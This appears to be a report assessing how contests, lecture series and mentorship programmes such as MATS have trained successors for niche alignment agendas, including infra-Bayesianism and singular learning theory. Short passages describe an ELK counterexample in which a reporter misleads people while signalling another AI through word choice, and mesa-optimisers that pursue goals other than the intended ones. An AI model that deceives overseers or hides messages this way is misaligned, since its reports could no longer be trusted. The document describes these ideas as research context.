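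The prize did have some effect on founders. Garrabrant's first winning post had sat in a drafts folder for months, about 20% written. Garrabrant credited the prize with getting it finished and with starting a habit of writing in public. Kosoy thought that the 2018 essay setting out the learning-theoretic agenda would probably not have existed without the prize, or would have come much later. Kosoy was normally reluctant to publish anything without a non-trivial theorem, and this contest seemed to welcome other kinds of writing. The essay won $7,500, which may have been money well spent even though it trained nobody directly, because every later learner can use a founder's account of what the agenda is for.

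### The latent-knowledge contest

ARC's contest in early 2022 was much larger. It was about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to answer honestly when it has the relevant information. In ARC's main example, an AI system guards a diamond. A predictor models what a camera will show, and a reporter answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. A good reporter bases its answers on the predictor's information about the diamond. Training might instead produce a reporter that predicts what a person watching the video would believe, and the two would give the same answers unless somebody tampered with the camera.

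In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 and said a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. To win, entrants had to propose a training method that survived every counterexample ARC had published. One popular idea was to reward the reporter for answers that another AI found useful. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that misleads people while passing information to the other AI through its choice of words.

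The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The prizes were an expensive way to get new research, but they look better as a way to teach, because someone who independently reaches the expert's ideas has understood the problem.

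One contest winner, Jacob Hilton, went on to lead the work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists him among eight people who shared $70,000. He later became ARC's executive director. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, has since returned to that post, and Hilton has stayed on as vice-president of research. Hilton has come closer than any other winner of these prizes to being a successor, because he has run the founder's organisation and written a paper with a newcomer, Wu.

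The contest may not have had much to do with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hiring Jacob Hilton. His MATS profile lists a PhD in set theory and earlier work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback and on interpretability. ARC would have had good reasons to hire him anyway, and no public source reports that the contest led to the job. Hilton is the only contest winner known to be among the five full-time researchers ARC lists. Another first-round winner, Sam Marks, later coauthored *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studies how language models represent true and false statements. Its question is close to ARC's, but its methods are different.

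### A prize meant to find Kosoy a colleague

The most direct test of whether prizes produce successors is one Kosoy announced in September 2022. ALTER, an Israeli non-profit, offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the learning-theoretic agenda in the following year. Kosoy said the "foremost reason" for the prize was to hire people to advance the agenda, and the winner would be considered for a research job.

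An entry needed either a new theorem that was difficult to prove or an unexpected definition with many natural properties. Four judges would each give up to 4 points, and an entry needed at least 12 of the 16 to win. Kosoy offered to answer technical questions and comment on well-written proposals but promised no mentoring, because the prize was partly a way to identify people who could already work with little guidance.

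There was exactly one submission, and it was not good enough to win.

Entrants had more than a year, so lack of time was probably not the main reason. The rules excluded anyone ALTER employed or supported, which may have ruled out some of the few people able to enter. But if explainers and forum posts had produced independent infra-Bayesian researchers in any number, $50,000 and a possible job should have attracted more than one of them.

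### Which tasks suit a bounty?

This problem had already come up in the comments on Abram Demski's advertisement for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism. One commenter proposed a bounty, since the latent-knowledge contest seemed to have gone well. Another replied that bounties suit "bitesize" contributions, where the sponsor wants many different attempts, and said they would not take on a long and difficult project for the chance of a prize, especially if winning depended on a subjective judgement.

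Suppose a mathematician needs six months to learn infra-Bayesianism and prove a good theorem, and has a one in five chance of winning $50,000. The expected payment is $10,000, and the most likely result is nothing. By contrast, one person estimated spending 20 to 30 hours on proposals for ARC's latent-knowledge prize that would have earned $15,000 if the rules had allowed it. ARC had written up its problem so that a stranger with some technical background could start making proposals within days. A founder who can write up part of an agenda this way can expect entries. Otherwise, it would probably be better to pay someone a salary.

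The case for small prizes is that they cost little and lead to introductions. The Berkeley organiser thought that a few extra people pursuing safety careers would justify the hours, which seems right if the contest caused them to pursue those careers. A third commenter under the advertisement suggested combining the two approaches by dividing the work into pieces of about two weeks, such as applying infra-Bayesianism to one example, paying a bounty for each, and offering jobs to whoever does them well. The bounties would then serve as a paid work trial, and people would earn a salary during the months of study.

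## Have lecture courses and summer schools produced researchers?

The infra-Bayesian prize received one entry in a year. Singular learning theory also requires graduate-level mathematics, but it has grown from a textbook with few readers outside Japan into a funded research group. During that time, its proponents ran a seminar, published a sequence of explanatory posts and gave more than 20 hours of public lectures, so its growth is probably the best evidence that teaching an agenda in public produces researchers.

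### The central idea, with one parameter

Training a model means searching for parameters with a low loss, a measure of how badly the model fits. Classical statistics mostly assumes that any change to the parameters changes the model's predictions. Neural networks violate that assumption, and statisticians call models that do so singular. In many neural networks, for instance, doubling the weights that lead into a unit and halving the weights that lead out of it leaves every output the same.

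Two models each have a single parameter w. For an input x, the first predicts wx and the second predicts w²x. If the correct prediction is always zero, apart from noise in the data, both models have exactly one best setting, w = 0. With squared error, the extra loss from any other setting is proportional to w² in the first model and w⁴ in the second, so the second model's loss is much flatter near zero. If the constant of proportionality is 1, an extra loss below 0.0001 requires w to be within 0.01 of zero in the first model but only within 0.1 in the second, a range ten times as wide. For an extra loss below 0.00000001, the second model's range is a hundred times as wide as the first's.

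The learning coefficient, λ, describes how quickly this range narrows. If the permitted extra loss is ε, the width of the range is proportional to ε^λ, so λ is 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second. The theory's founder, Sumio Watanabe, proved that if the model can represent the truth, a Bayesian learner with n data points should expect an extra log loss of about λ/n on new data. With 1,000 points, that is 0.0005 for the first model and 0.00025 for the second. Counting parameters or best settings would not reveal this difference.

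In a larger model the best settings can form lines, surfaces or crossing curves, and λ varies from region to region. A Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the average loss there, ignoring smaller terms. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who brought the theory to alignment, described an example with ten parameters to Filan (2024), the host of AXRP. In one region the loss is a sum of ten squares, so λ = 5, and in a second, simpler region it is a sum of eight squares, so λ = 4. If the loss is 0.01 higher in the simpler region, the learner favours that region up to about 650 data points and then jumps to the more accurate one.

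Murfet and his collaborators hoped to find similar jumps during neural network training, because they might reveal when a model acquires a dangerous capability. Networks learn by gradient descent instead of Bayesian updating, so the theory alone couldn't establish that the jumps would occur. Murfet told Filan that his group had found four or five stages of training in language models with about three million parameters, mostly invisible in the loss curve. In 2024 he was still unsure whether this holds for very large models, although by the end of that year Timaeus had applied the main techniques to models with billions of parameters.

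### From a textbook to an organisation

Watanabe published the first main results as a book in 2009 and followed it with a second textbook in 2018. Murfet, an algebraic geometer at the University of Melbourne, came across the first book while looking for a way to apply his own mathematics to deep learning. He took it for "some kind of crazy theory", put it away and came back to it later. The textbook did produce a researcher, but he had already spent decades on the kind of mathematics it required.

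Murfet worked through singular learning theory with a few students, and his group ran a weekly online seminar. *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory* (Carroll, 2023) lists four master's theses on the theory from October 2021 to October 2022. One was Liam Carroll's, which Murfet supervised.

At first the group was not working on alignment. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later a member of the core team at Timaeus, emailed Murfet to ask what the theory could contribute to it. Murfet missed the first email and, when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, replied that he didn't think the theory was useful for alignment. He most readily understood Kosoy's and Garrabrant's alignment research, which seemed to have little to do with statistics. He changed his mind after reading more about the alignment problem. By mid-2023 he had outlined a programme, now called developmental interpretability, for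 studying how structure forms in a network as it trains.

The public teaching began at about the same time. Carroll used a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to turn his thesis into a series of posts, which he published in June 2023 to accompany a two-week summit. The posts assumed only basic Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus. *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023) announced a first week of online lectures for anyone with the equivalent of a technical degree, on subjects from thermodynamics and algebraic geometry to alignment. The Topos Institute (2023), a research institute in Berkeley, live-streamed the lectures. The second week was in person, with research talks, open discussions and a hackathon for building tools.

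Three more events followed that autumn, in Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford. *Apply now for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference* recommended Carroll's posts and the recorded lectures as preparation for Oxford, so the conference needed only a recap of the basics before moving on to new work. In October 2023, four months after the summit, Timaeus announced its launch with a $142,000 grant through Manifund.

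| Person | Way into the theory | Later work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Murfet | Read Watanabe's textbook as a professional mathematician | Established the alignment agenda |
| Liam Carroll | Master's thesis under Murfet, 2021 | Wrote the explainer sequence, then coauthored research papers |
| Edmund Lau | PhD at Melbourne | First author of a 2023 paper on estimating the learning coefficient |
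| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Master's thesis, 2022 | Coauthored the 2024 paper on stages of training |
| Jesse Hoogland | Physics degree, then MATS; wrote introductory posts | Directs Timaeus and was first author of the 2024 paper |
| George Wang | Research assistant at Timaeus | Coauthored papers from 2023 to 2026 |

### What did the lectures contribute?

The lectures deserve little credit for the early papers. The paper on stages of training, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), had six authors: Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts, Carroll, Murfet and Susan Wei, a statistician at Melbourne. At least five of them knew the theory before the summit. Murfet and Wei had coauthored an introduction to it in 2022, Carroll and Farrugia-Roberts had written their theses, and Hoogland had published the posts that Carroll recommended as preliminary reading.

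The lectures did bring in people from outside this circle. Filan first heard of the theory from Hoogland at a conference. After several other people mentioned it, he took a week off to attend the summer lectures. He can be heard on the recordings asking what he called basic questions, and the following year he interviewed Murfet at length. Leon Lang used a single lecture slide as the basis for a public note on how a zeta function enters the proof of Watanabe's main formula. In 2026 he coauthored the release of course materials that include lecture notes on singular learning theory. Both cases are good evidence that lectures can produce people who read and explain the theory.

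But the agenda had several other advantages. Murfet was a university mathematician, so students could learn the theory under his supervision for a year or more and earn degrees for it. The theory already had a literature in stable notation and a formula for comparing models that statisticians used widely, while a newcomer to infra-Bayesianism in 2021 had neither. It also led to experiments on neural networks, so people from physics or machine learning could contribute before they had mastered the proofs. Someone who can program can help measure λ in a small network, whereas until recently the usual way to contribute to infra-Bayesianism was to prove a theorem.

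Money mattered too. Carroll had a grant for the explainer, then support from another funder, Lightspeed Grants, to work as an independent researcher. He now has a post at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. Timaeus jointly funds the post, according to the institute's *Liam Carroll*. Kosoy's appeal to fund a third researcher raised nothing on the same website where Timaeus raised its first $142,000. Donors may have judged the theories differently, or they may have preferred a team that had already run a successful summit. If they were swayed by the summit, the lectures would have produced researchers indirectly, by raising the money to employ them.

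Because this agenda had all these advantages within a few years, we can't tell how much each contributed. The order of events suggests that supervision produced the first contributors, and that the lectures then helped them find an audience, collaborators and perhaps funders. An agenda with good public lectures but no university group would be a better comparison.

### Has anyone become independent of Murfet?

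Contributors are easy to find. Timaeus credited its early research to its own staff, a group at Melbourne and independent researchers. People not listed as authors on that research also produced results. When a commenter asked for evidence of jumps in real training, one of the researchers answering for Timaeus pointed to a post by Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob on networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces.

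Independence is harder to establish. Murfet coauthored Lau's 2023 paper, the 2024 paper on stages, and *Patterning* (2026), which Wang wrote with him more than two years after Wang's first paper on the subject. None of the three passes the test of a new result without the founder. Lau, Hoogland and Wang may still be able to work alone, since the senior researcher in a university group often signs papers whose problems the students chose. This custom doesn't apply to a lone theorist who posts on a forum. Carroll now builds tools for AI safety assurance at a different institution, which may be a better place to look for independent work.

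The agenda is nevertheless in a stronger position than one that depends on a single person. Timaeus advertised for research leads, scientists and engineers to start in April 2025, at salaries of $70,000 to $140,000. In January 2026 the research community's website, Developmental Interpretability, listed new papers whose first authors, Gordon and Elliott, were not among the staff and collaborators Timaeus named at its launch. If Murfet left, Timaeus would still have a reason to find someone to take over the research.

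### The MIRI Summer Fellows Program

An older summer school, the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, also contributed indirectly to Timaeus. Evan Hubinger started alignment research there. He later supervised Hoogland at MATS, was one of four people who led Timaeus's first grant, and became one of its advisers.

MIRI ran the programme each summer from 2015 to 2019 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills. In 2016 it had 14 attendees and lasted 16 days. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* describes a programme that opened with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by two days on MIRI's research agenda, three days of joint research and three days of other activities, such as forecasting practice and one-to-one conversations with researchers. Two days is very little time to teach mathematical research, so most of the value must have come from elsewhere.

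The recap counted one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers recruited from the 2015 programme. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credited that year's programme and six summer workshops, taken together, with job offers to Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant joined full-time in December 2015 and later founded the finite factored sets agenda. But he was already proposing a conjecture about how an agent should reason about actions it doesn't take at the first of the year's workshops. (Sam Eisenstat showed that both the conjecture and a revised version were false.) The events usefully let MIRI see a capable mathematician at work and offer him a job, but they probably didn't give him his ability.

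For 2018, MIRI (2018) reported more than 170 applications for 30 places, compared with 50 for 20 the year before, so the admission rate fell from 40% to less than 18%. This stricter selection makes it harder to credit the teaching with what the fellows did next. MIRI thought the 2018 programme was better than earlier ones at starting collaborations, both among participants and with its own staff. On one day the organisers gave everybody time to write up their ideas for the Alignment Forum, and *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (2018) collects the 28 resulting posts.

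The programme's best-known product is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It is about trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, which Hubinger and colleagues called mesa-optimisers. Training selects a model for good performance, but the model's goal may not be the one its designers intended. For example, if a model trained on mazes learned to seek something that was always near the exit in training, it could plan skilfully in a new maze and still go to the wrong place. The problem of giving such models the intended goal became known as inner alignment.

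In a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment*, Hubinger explained how the paper began. He was a programming intern at MIRI when he attended the programme, and heard people discussing the problem under the name "optimization daemons". He and some other participants decided to investigate it. The paper led to conversations with Paul Christiano and an internship at OpenAI, after which Hubinger returned to MIRI as a researcher.

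This is the clearest example of a short programme leading to important research. Hubinger already ran an effective altruism club and had an internship at MIRI, so he might well have become an alignment researcher anyway. The problem was also already under discussion. But without the programme, he would have been much less likely to write this paper with these people. MIRI had recruited Garrabrant, the fifth author, through its 2015 events, and four years later he was helping newcomers to publish.

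This was not succession, however. Hubinger told the Future of Life Institute that his approach was quite different from many others at MIRI. They expected scaled-up machine learning to be very hard to align and looked for another way to build AI, while he looked for methods that would work for systems like the existing ones. Garrabrant also started a new agenda. The programme seems to have been good at finding people who would found agendas, and they are not necessarily the people who would continue someone else's.

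Its stated aims were consistent with this. MIRI (2019) wanted participants to understand the field's main disagreements and learn to evaluate proposals and "locate a good question". Someone who can do that may decide that the best question lies outside the teacher's agenda.

### Courses in explaining and in theory

The Distillation for Alignment Practicum was a more direct response to Wentworth's call for distillers. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes plans for a six-week trial run starting in September 2022, with three to five groups of three or four people. Applicants needed to have completed an introductory alignment course or have equivalent knowledge. Participants would spend two weeks on what makes a good explanation, one on understanding difficult material, two on writing, and the last on reviewing their methods. Callum McDougall, a winner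 of the Berkeley contest, helped lead the practicum. Wentworth had advised rebuilding an earlier version from scratch.

One applicant thought the start was too theoretical and that people should write something short in the first week, get feedback and improve it. This seems right, since the earlier distillers said they had learned a lot from writing. A more basic limitation is that each participant chose their own text, so the facilitator might not know the agenda it covered well enough to suggest an open problem.

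The Iliad Intensive is much closer to a university course. Iliad is an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, and its Intensive is a full-time course that usually lasts four weeks. Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel (2026) released its notes, coding problems and mathematical exercises with solutions as *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials*, which around 20 people helped develop for the April 2026 cohort. The syllabus includes learning theory, agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are and how ideal ones would reason) and interpretability, so students can compare several agendas before choosing one. That should help founders looking for recruits, but four weeks is too short to take anyone very far into each of so many subjects.

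Iliad has tried to provide a next step for students who have learned the vocabulary in its month-long Intensive. Those who do excellent work may go on to its fellowship, which offered three months of mentored research in autumn 2026. Iliad also holds an annual conference for more than 100 people, where participants can propose and lead their own sessions and students could meet possible collaborators.

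It is too early to judge the results. Members of the April 2026 cohort can't pass the two-year test until 2028, and those who continue to the fellowship can't pass it until later. Iliad selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. If it keeps those scores, it could compare participants with narrowly rejected applicants to check for a selection effect.

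## What have mentored streams at MATS produced for niche agendas?

MATS has placed newcomers with individual alignment researchers since the winter of 2021–22, and Kosoy and Wentworth have both been mentors. It publishes a lot of data about its alumni, but not which of them stayed in their mentor's agenda. Most of the evidence on whether a few months with a founder can produce someone who continues the founder's work therefore comes from a few individual cases.

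### From application to extension

Applicants first choose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who get through then apply to streams within those tracks, a step MATS compares to applying to PhD supervisors. Each stream has its own research agenda and one or more mentors, who may ask for an interview, work test or writing sample.

The main programme is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with some fellows in London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps with planning and obstacles. They usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts received. The extension is especially important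 for a niche agenda, because a fellow who needs three months to learn the vocabulary would otherwise have no time left for research.

Kosoy's stream offered little more than the minimum contact. According to MATS's *Agent Foundations*, fellows had a one-hour group video call each week, a shared Slack workspace where they could expect a reply within a day or two, and detailed feedback on drafts. Over twelve weeks, the calls gave the whole group about twelve hours with the agenda's founder. Kosoy was looking for people who could already do mathematical research and only had to learn this agenda. The ideal candidate had proved difficult original theorems and knew some functional analysis, topology and theory of computation.

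The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran the latent-knowledge contest, can offer much more than a weekly call. Its fellows work in its offices and often meet their mentor for two or three hours a week. MATS expects a typical ARC fellow to spend about a quarter of their time, or about 100 hours over a ten-week programme, collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. That is probably a much better way to pick up tacit knowledge, but it requires several researchers in one place, which a founder working with one or two colleagues could not provide.

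### A bigger programme with less theory

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative launched the programme with Evan Hubinger, according to Longterm Wiki's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*. MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". The fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, according to Longterm Wiki. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors. That year MATS began running three cohorts a year instead of two, and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. Theory is now one of seven tracks.

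For autumn 2026, MATS described eight streams in the theory track. Their subjects were:

- when people can justifiably trust an AI system, with Abram Demski as mentor
- ARC's attempt to explain mathematically how neural networks produce their outputs
- simplified models of what happens in deep learning
- how to make AI better at conceptual questions whose answers are hard to check
- whether AI systems have moral status
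- how neural networks represent their beliefs about hidden states of the world
- theories of intelligence that apply to many interacting agents
- AI systems that can prove their outputs correct

MATS's *George Robinson* describes another, apparently for the same cohort, on heuristic arguments, which are reasons short of a proof to believe a mathematical statement.

None of these streams is on Kosoy's, Wentworth's or Garrabrant's agenda. Demski's stream is the closest to Kosoy's agenda, because it studies when one learning process with limited computing power should come to trust another. An earlier version of MATS's theory page listed seven streams. Three are also in the later list, and one of the other four was on singular learning theory, the largest of this report's four cases. MATS still has niche theory streams, but none of those described for autumn 2026 is on any of the four agendas.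 No public source explains why. The founders may have chosen not to mentor that season.

### What the alumni figures show

In 2024 MATS published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people replied, or 46% of those eligible. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% said they were "conducting alignment research independently". "Independently" here means without an employer, so the figure doesn't show who chose their research problems.

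The two groups add up to 78% of respondents, or about 56 of the 72 people who replied. If those 72 were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 alumni and about 85 did not reply. The share among all alumni depends on what those 85 were doing.

| Share of the 85 non-respondents doing alignment work | Total doing alignment work | Share of all 157 alumni |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56 | 36% |
| 39%, half the rate among respondents | 89 | 57% |
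| 78%, the same rate as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| 100% | 141 | 90% |

The extremes are unlikely. People who have left a field are probably less inclined to answer a survey about it, so the true figure was more likely below 78% than above it.

When asked about different parts of the programme, 82% of respondents described their peers as the most valuable part or a significant portion of the value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. One alumnus thought the greatest benefit came from quickly absorbing experienced researchers' picture of the world, mostly through mentorship but also through other contact with them. Another had been in "continuous productive research dialogue" with their mentor for almost two years. The importance of peers may both help and hurt a niche agenda, because most of a fellow's peers work on something else and expose the fellow to many alternatives.

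MATS found that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. This is bad news for small agendas, whose founders are often busy and have taught few people. However, MATS did not publish ratings by stream, so outsiders can't check whether the founders of niche agendas did worse.

The survey also gives some idea of what the programme caused. Sixty-eight per cent had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a LessWrong post. Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though "possibly" is weak enough to make the figure hard to interpret. A few respondents had complaints. One thought the research proposal and five-minute talk had taken quite a lot of time away from research, and another said the experience had made them feel they did not belong in the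 AI safety community.

In its 2026 publicity, MATS counts more than 500 researchers trained and more than 200 papers with over 12,300 citations. It reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have cofounded AI safety start-ups that are still active. The start-ups it lists include Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. The 80% may be more reliable than the earlier 78%, because MATS said after the 2024 survey that it was looking up where each alumnus had ended up instead of relying on replies.

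But all of these figures measure success for the field as a whole. The 80% includes fellows who spend three months on infra-Bayesianism and then take a job testing language models, as well as those who go on to prove infra-Bayesian theorems for ten years, so it doesn't measure how many fellows in niche streams continue with their agendas. Papers and citations are even less informative, because fellows in these streams have mostly published forum posts.

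### Who stayed with Kosoy and Wentworth?

MATS could easily produce the missing figure, since it knows who was in each stream. Outsiders would find it hard even to compile a list of fellows.

LessWrong's index of posts on infra-Bayesianism includes several technical posts by people other than the founders, but only one title mentions SERI MATS. That post is Yegreg's sprint post on quantum logic from February 2023, and taking part in a sprint doesn't necessarily mean having a place in Kosoy's stream. Yegreg was still posting about the theory a year later. Hanna Gabor and Viktoria Malyasova also have technical posts in the index from 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show whether either was a fellow.

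Thomas Larsen is the only fellow in Wentworth's stream who is easy to identify. He published an explainer of infra-Bayesianism in May 2022, joined the stream that summer, and returned to MATS the following winter to work with Nate Soares of MIRI. In a MATS testimonial reproduced by Longterm Wiki, he estimates that he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone. His alternative had been "independently learning infra-bayesianism because I liked math", without his own view of which parts of alignment mattered. During the programme he wrote a detailed overview of approaches to AI safety. He continued his work at MIRI and then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation.

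| Person | Link with a stream | Work during the programme | Later work in that agenda | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Matolcsi | Fellow with Kosoy until early 2023 | A technical post and a critical review | Two more posts in April 2023 | Planned to look into other approaches |
| Yegreg | Took part in a SERI MATS research sprint; place in the stream unconfirmed | A post on quantum logic | Posts on infra-Bayesian logic (2023) and quantum mechanics (2024) | Unknown |
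| Thomas Larsen | Fellow with Wentworth, summer 2022 | An overview of AI safety approaches | None known | MIRI, then the Center for AI Policy |

Neither confirmed fellow is known to have become an independent researcher in the mentor's agenda. Yegreg came closer, but the index has no post by Yegreg after February 2024, so Yegreg does not pass the two-year test on this evidence. A success rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody has published the number of fellows. There were more, since Matolcsi referred to other mentees studying different parts of infra-Bayesianism.

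Larsen's case shows how a good programme can draw people away from a niche agenda. Before MATS, he was teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he enjoyed the mathematics. The programme gave him a broader view of alignment, and he moved into policy. If he judged correctly where he could do the most good, this was an excellent result for MATS, but neither Kosoy nor Wentworth gained a successor.

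### What Matolcsi learned

David Matolcsi, the mathematician who reported Kosoy's estimate that three people fully understood the original infra-Bayesian sequence, applied to Kosoy's stream because he thought its agenda was the closest to his background in pure mathematics. In February 2023, towards the end of his fellowship, he published two long posts about the agenda on the same day.

In the technical one, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), he examined how far the theory solves the problem that motivated it. A good ordinary learner has low regret under each of its hypotheses, which means if the hypothesis is true, the learner does almost as well as if it had known that from the start. This gives no guarantee about how well the learner does when none of its hypotheses is true.

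In a later version of Matolcsi's example, an agent predicts a string of 0s and 1s. Its hypotheses cover only strings that a machine with finite memory could produce. Suppose the actual string has a 1 at every position divisible by a square number greater than 1 (4, 8, 9, 12 and so on) and a 0 everywhere else. Suppose also that the agent guesses every digit wrong as long as the string follows this pattern. None of the machines is likely to follow the pattern for long, so this defect adds little to the agent's regret under any hypothesis. By the usual standard, the agent is still a good learner, even though it gets every digit of the actual string wrong.

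Infra-Bayesian agents do better here. Their hypotheses are laws that determine only part of what happens, and they plan as if an adversary called Murphy, who knows their policy, controlled the rest. One possible law is that every fourth digit is 1 and Murphy chooses the others. An agent that always guesses 1 at those positions gets at least a quarter of the digits right whatever Murphy does, so any agent with low regret under this law must do about as well. Such an agent can't have the defect, because Murphy could then produce the whole pattern without breaking the law, and the agent would get every digit wrong.

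The guarantee does not cover which digits the agent gets right. An agent that always guessed 0 would be correct about 61% of the time without learning that every fourth digit is 1. Matolcsi found this only moderately satisfying. Kosoy thought a guarantee about particular digits might be the wrong thing to ask for, because a wrong guess could make other digits easier to predict, and the agent's overall performance is what matters.

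Matolcsi also found a case where too much good luck causes trouble. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It also stubs its toe in the rain, as it expects in a world that Murphy controls. Then the sun comes out and it finds a coin, which together are worth more to it than avoiding a burn. None of its laws accounts for this much good luck, so low regret under those laws doesn't limit what it does next, and it might touch the stove. He admitted that the story was somewhat unfair, since a law that accounted for most of the good luck would prevent the problem.

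The best repair he had heard of was a law that limits the average harm from everything unrelated to the stove. But if the average covers a fixed period, an environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually break every such law. If it covers the agent's whole life, the law has to refer to the length of that life, and the agent can't test some of these laws without unreasonable harm to itself. For example, stoves might burn the agent for the first half of its life and turn things to gold afterwards, which the agent could discover only by burning itself until then.

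Matolcsi concluded that the guarantees anyone could prove were still "pretty weak", but that the theory might be bringing a solution closer. He took the theorems from the existing literature and from Kosoy, but the later examples were his own. On the five-level scale he was clearly an explainer, and the examples probably made him a borderline contributor. After three and a half months in the stream, he had got further than most people who studied the theory alone.

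In March 2023 Wentworth, the founder of another niche agenda, offered $500 for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. Matolcsi, whom the founder of infra-Bayesianism had trained, wrote a shorter, non-technical account in response.

### His case against the agenda

The other February post was a long critical review. It advised new researchers to look for other directions, for several reasons.

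Matolcsi doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would resemble ideal agents closely enough for a theory of such agents to help. He imagined a system about as capable as Napoleon and the physicist Edward Teller combined. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he learned something new, so he very loosely approximated an ideal agent. But a better mathematical theory of ideal agents would not have helped British generals predict his movements or his schoolteacher raise him to be peaceful.

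Matolcsi had also expected more results, because the introductory posts describe deep problems and then present a great deal of mathematics, which he assumed solved most of them. The mathematics contained very few theorems showing that an infra-Bayesian agent has a desirable property that AIXI, the best-known model of an ideal agent, lacks. It also didn't solve the problem of traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm before the agent can learn to avoid them. He thought this was unsurprising given that basically two people had worked on the theory for a few years, and he thought it handled Newcomb's problem well. But with so few results, a newcomer had little reason to prefer Kosoy's best guess to their own.

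His most serious objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later part of the agenda in which an agent's values depend on which computations the universe runs. Its monotonicity principle prevents the agent from giving any computation a negative value. The agent can regard suffering as worthless but not as bad, so it would create a world full of torture if that got it an ice cream.

In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (April 2023), Matolcsi argued that the problem was not confined to physicalism. Many people think that running an identical simulation of someone's suffering twice is less than twice as bad as running it once. If the badness grows with the square root of the number of copies, going from no copies to one adds 1 unit of badness, but going from a million to a million and one adds only 0.0005. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about everything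 it knows nothing about, such as the insides of quarks, so it acts as if there were already an enormous number of copies and one more made almost no difference. It doesn't assume that there are hidden ice creams, because those would be good, so a single ice cream can outweigh a century of torture.

He also had advice about recruitment. He had met other pure mathematicians who became convinced that alignment mattered and then took up infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical option. Looking back, he thought this was a poor way to choose a research topic and compared himself to a man with a hammer looking for nails.

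### Kosoy's replies

In her own assessment of physicalism, Kosoy called monotonicity's apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework, and wrote that every solution she knew had some strange philosophical consequence. But in a reply to the April post, she argued that the problem arises only if the agent considers it possible that anything at all is being simulated somewhere. Physicalism makes that assumption because it has useful mathematical consequences, and she did not yet know whether it was necessary. She was suggesting directions for research that might one day justify enough confidence to build a powerful AI on these foundations, and was not proposing that anyone do so soon.

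She had sometimes offered the further defence that, if the universe is finite, making suffering uses up resources that could make happiness, so the agent would have a reason to avoid it. Matolcsi didn't find this reassuring, because an agent that had already created most ordinary pleasures might want the new experience of rescuing someone from a torture chamber, and it wouldn't count the torture itself as bad.

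They also disagreed about what counts as a result. Matolcsi distinguished between internal results, which matter to people who already use a theory, and external results, which answer questions that others had before the theory existed. In complex analysis, Cauchy's integral formula is internal, and the proof of the prime number theorem is external. He thought infra-Bayesianism had many internal results but few external ones, such as its treatment of Newcomb's problem. Kosoy answered that the original question was how to build a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and that infra-Bayesianism was meant to be part of that theory. She argued that a simple guarantee about repeated choices might look internal, but a sufficiently powerful one would be strong evidence that an algorithm was close to general intelligence.

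Matolcsi hoped somebody would write a follow-up within a year or two. His complaint about results is weaker now than in 2023, because Kosoy and Pathak have found a class of problems that an infra-Bayesian learner can solve efficiently, and the SPAR participants have built a working agent. Gelb's introduction is the kind of readable text Matolcsi advised newcomers to wait for. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren posted *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, so at least one person has worked on the problem that Matolcsi considered fatal. The Napoleon argument is as strong as before, because more theorems can't settle whether real AI systems will resemble the ideal agents in the theorems.

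### Does a well-trained critic count as a success?

The mentorship did not produce a successor. Matolcsi did not continue the agenda, and the LessWrong index has nothing by him after April 2023. His review may also have deterred one or two people who would have continued it, since the field is small and the warning came from one of the few people who have studied the theory closely.

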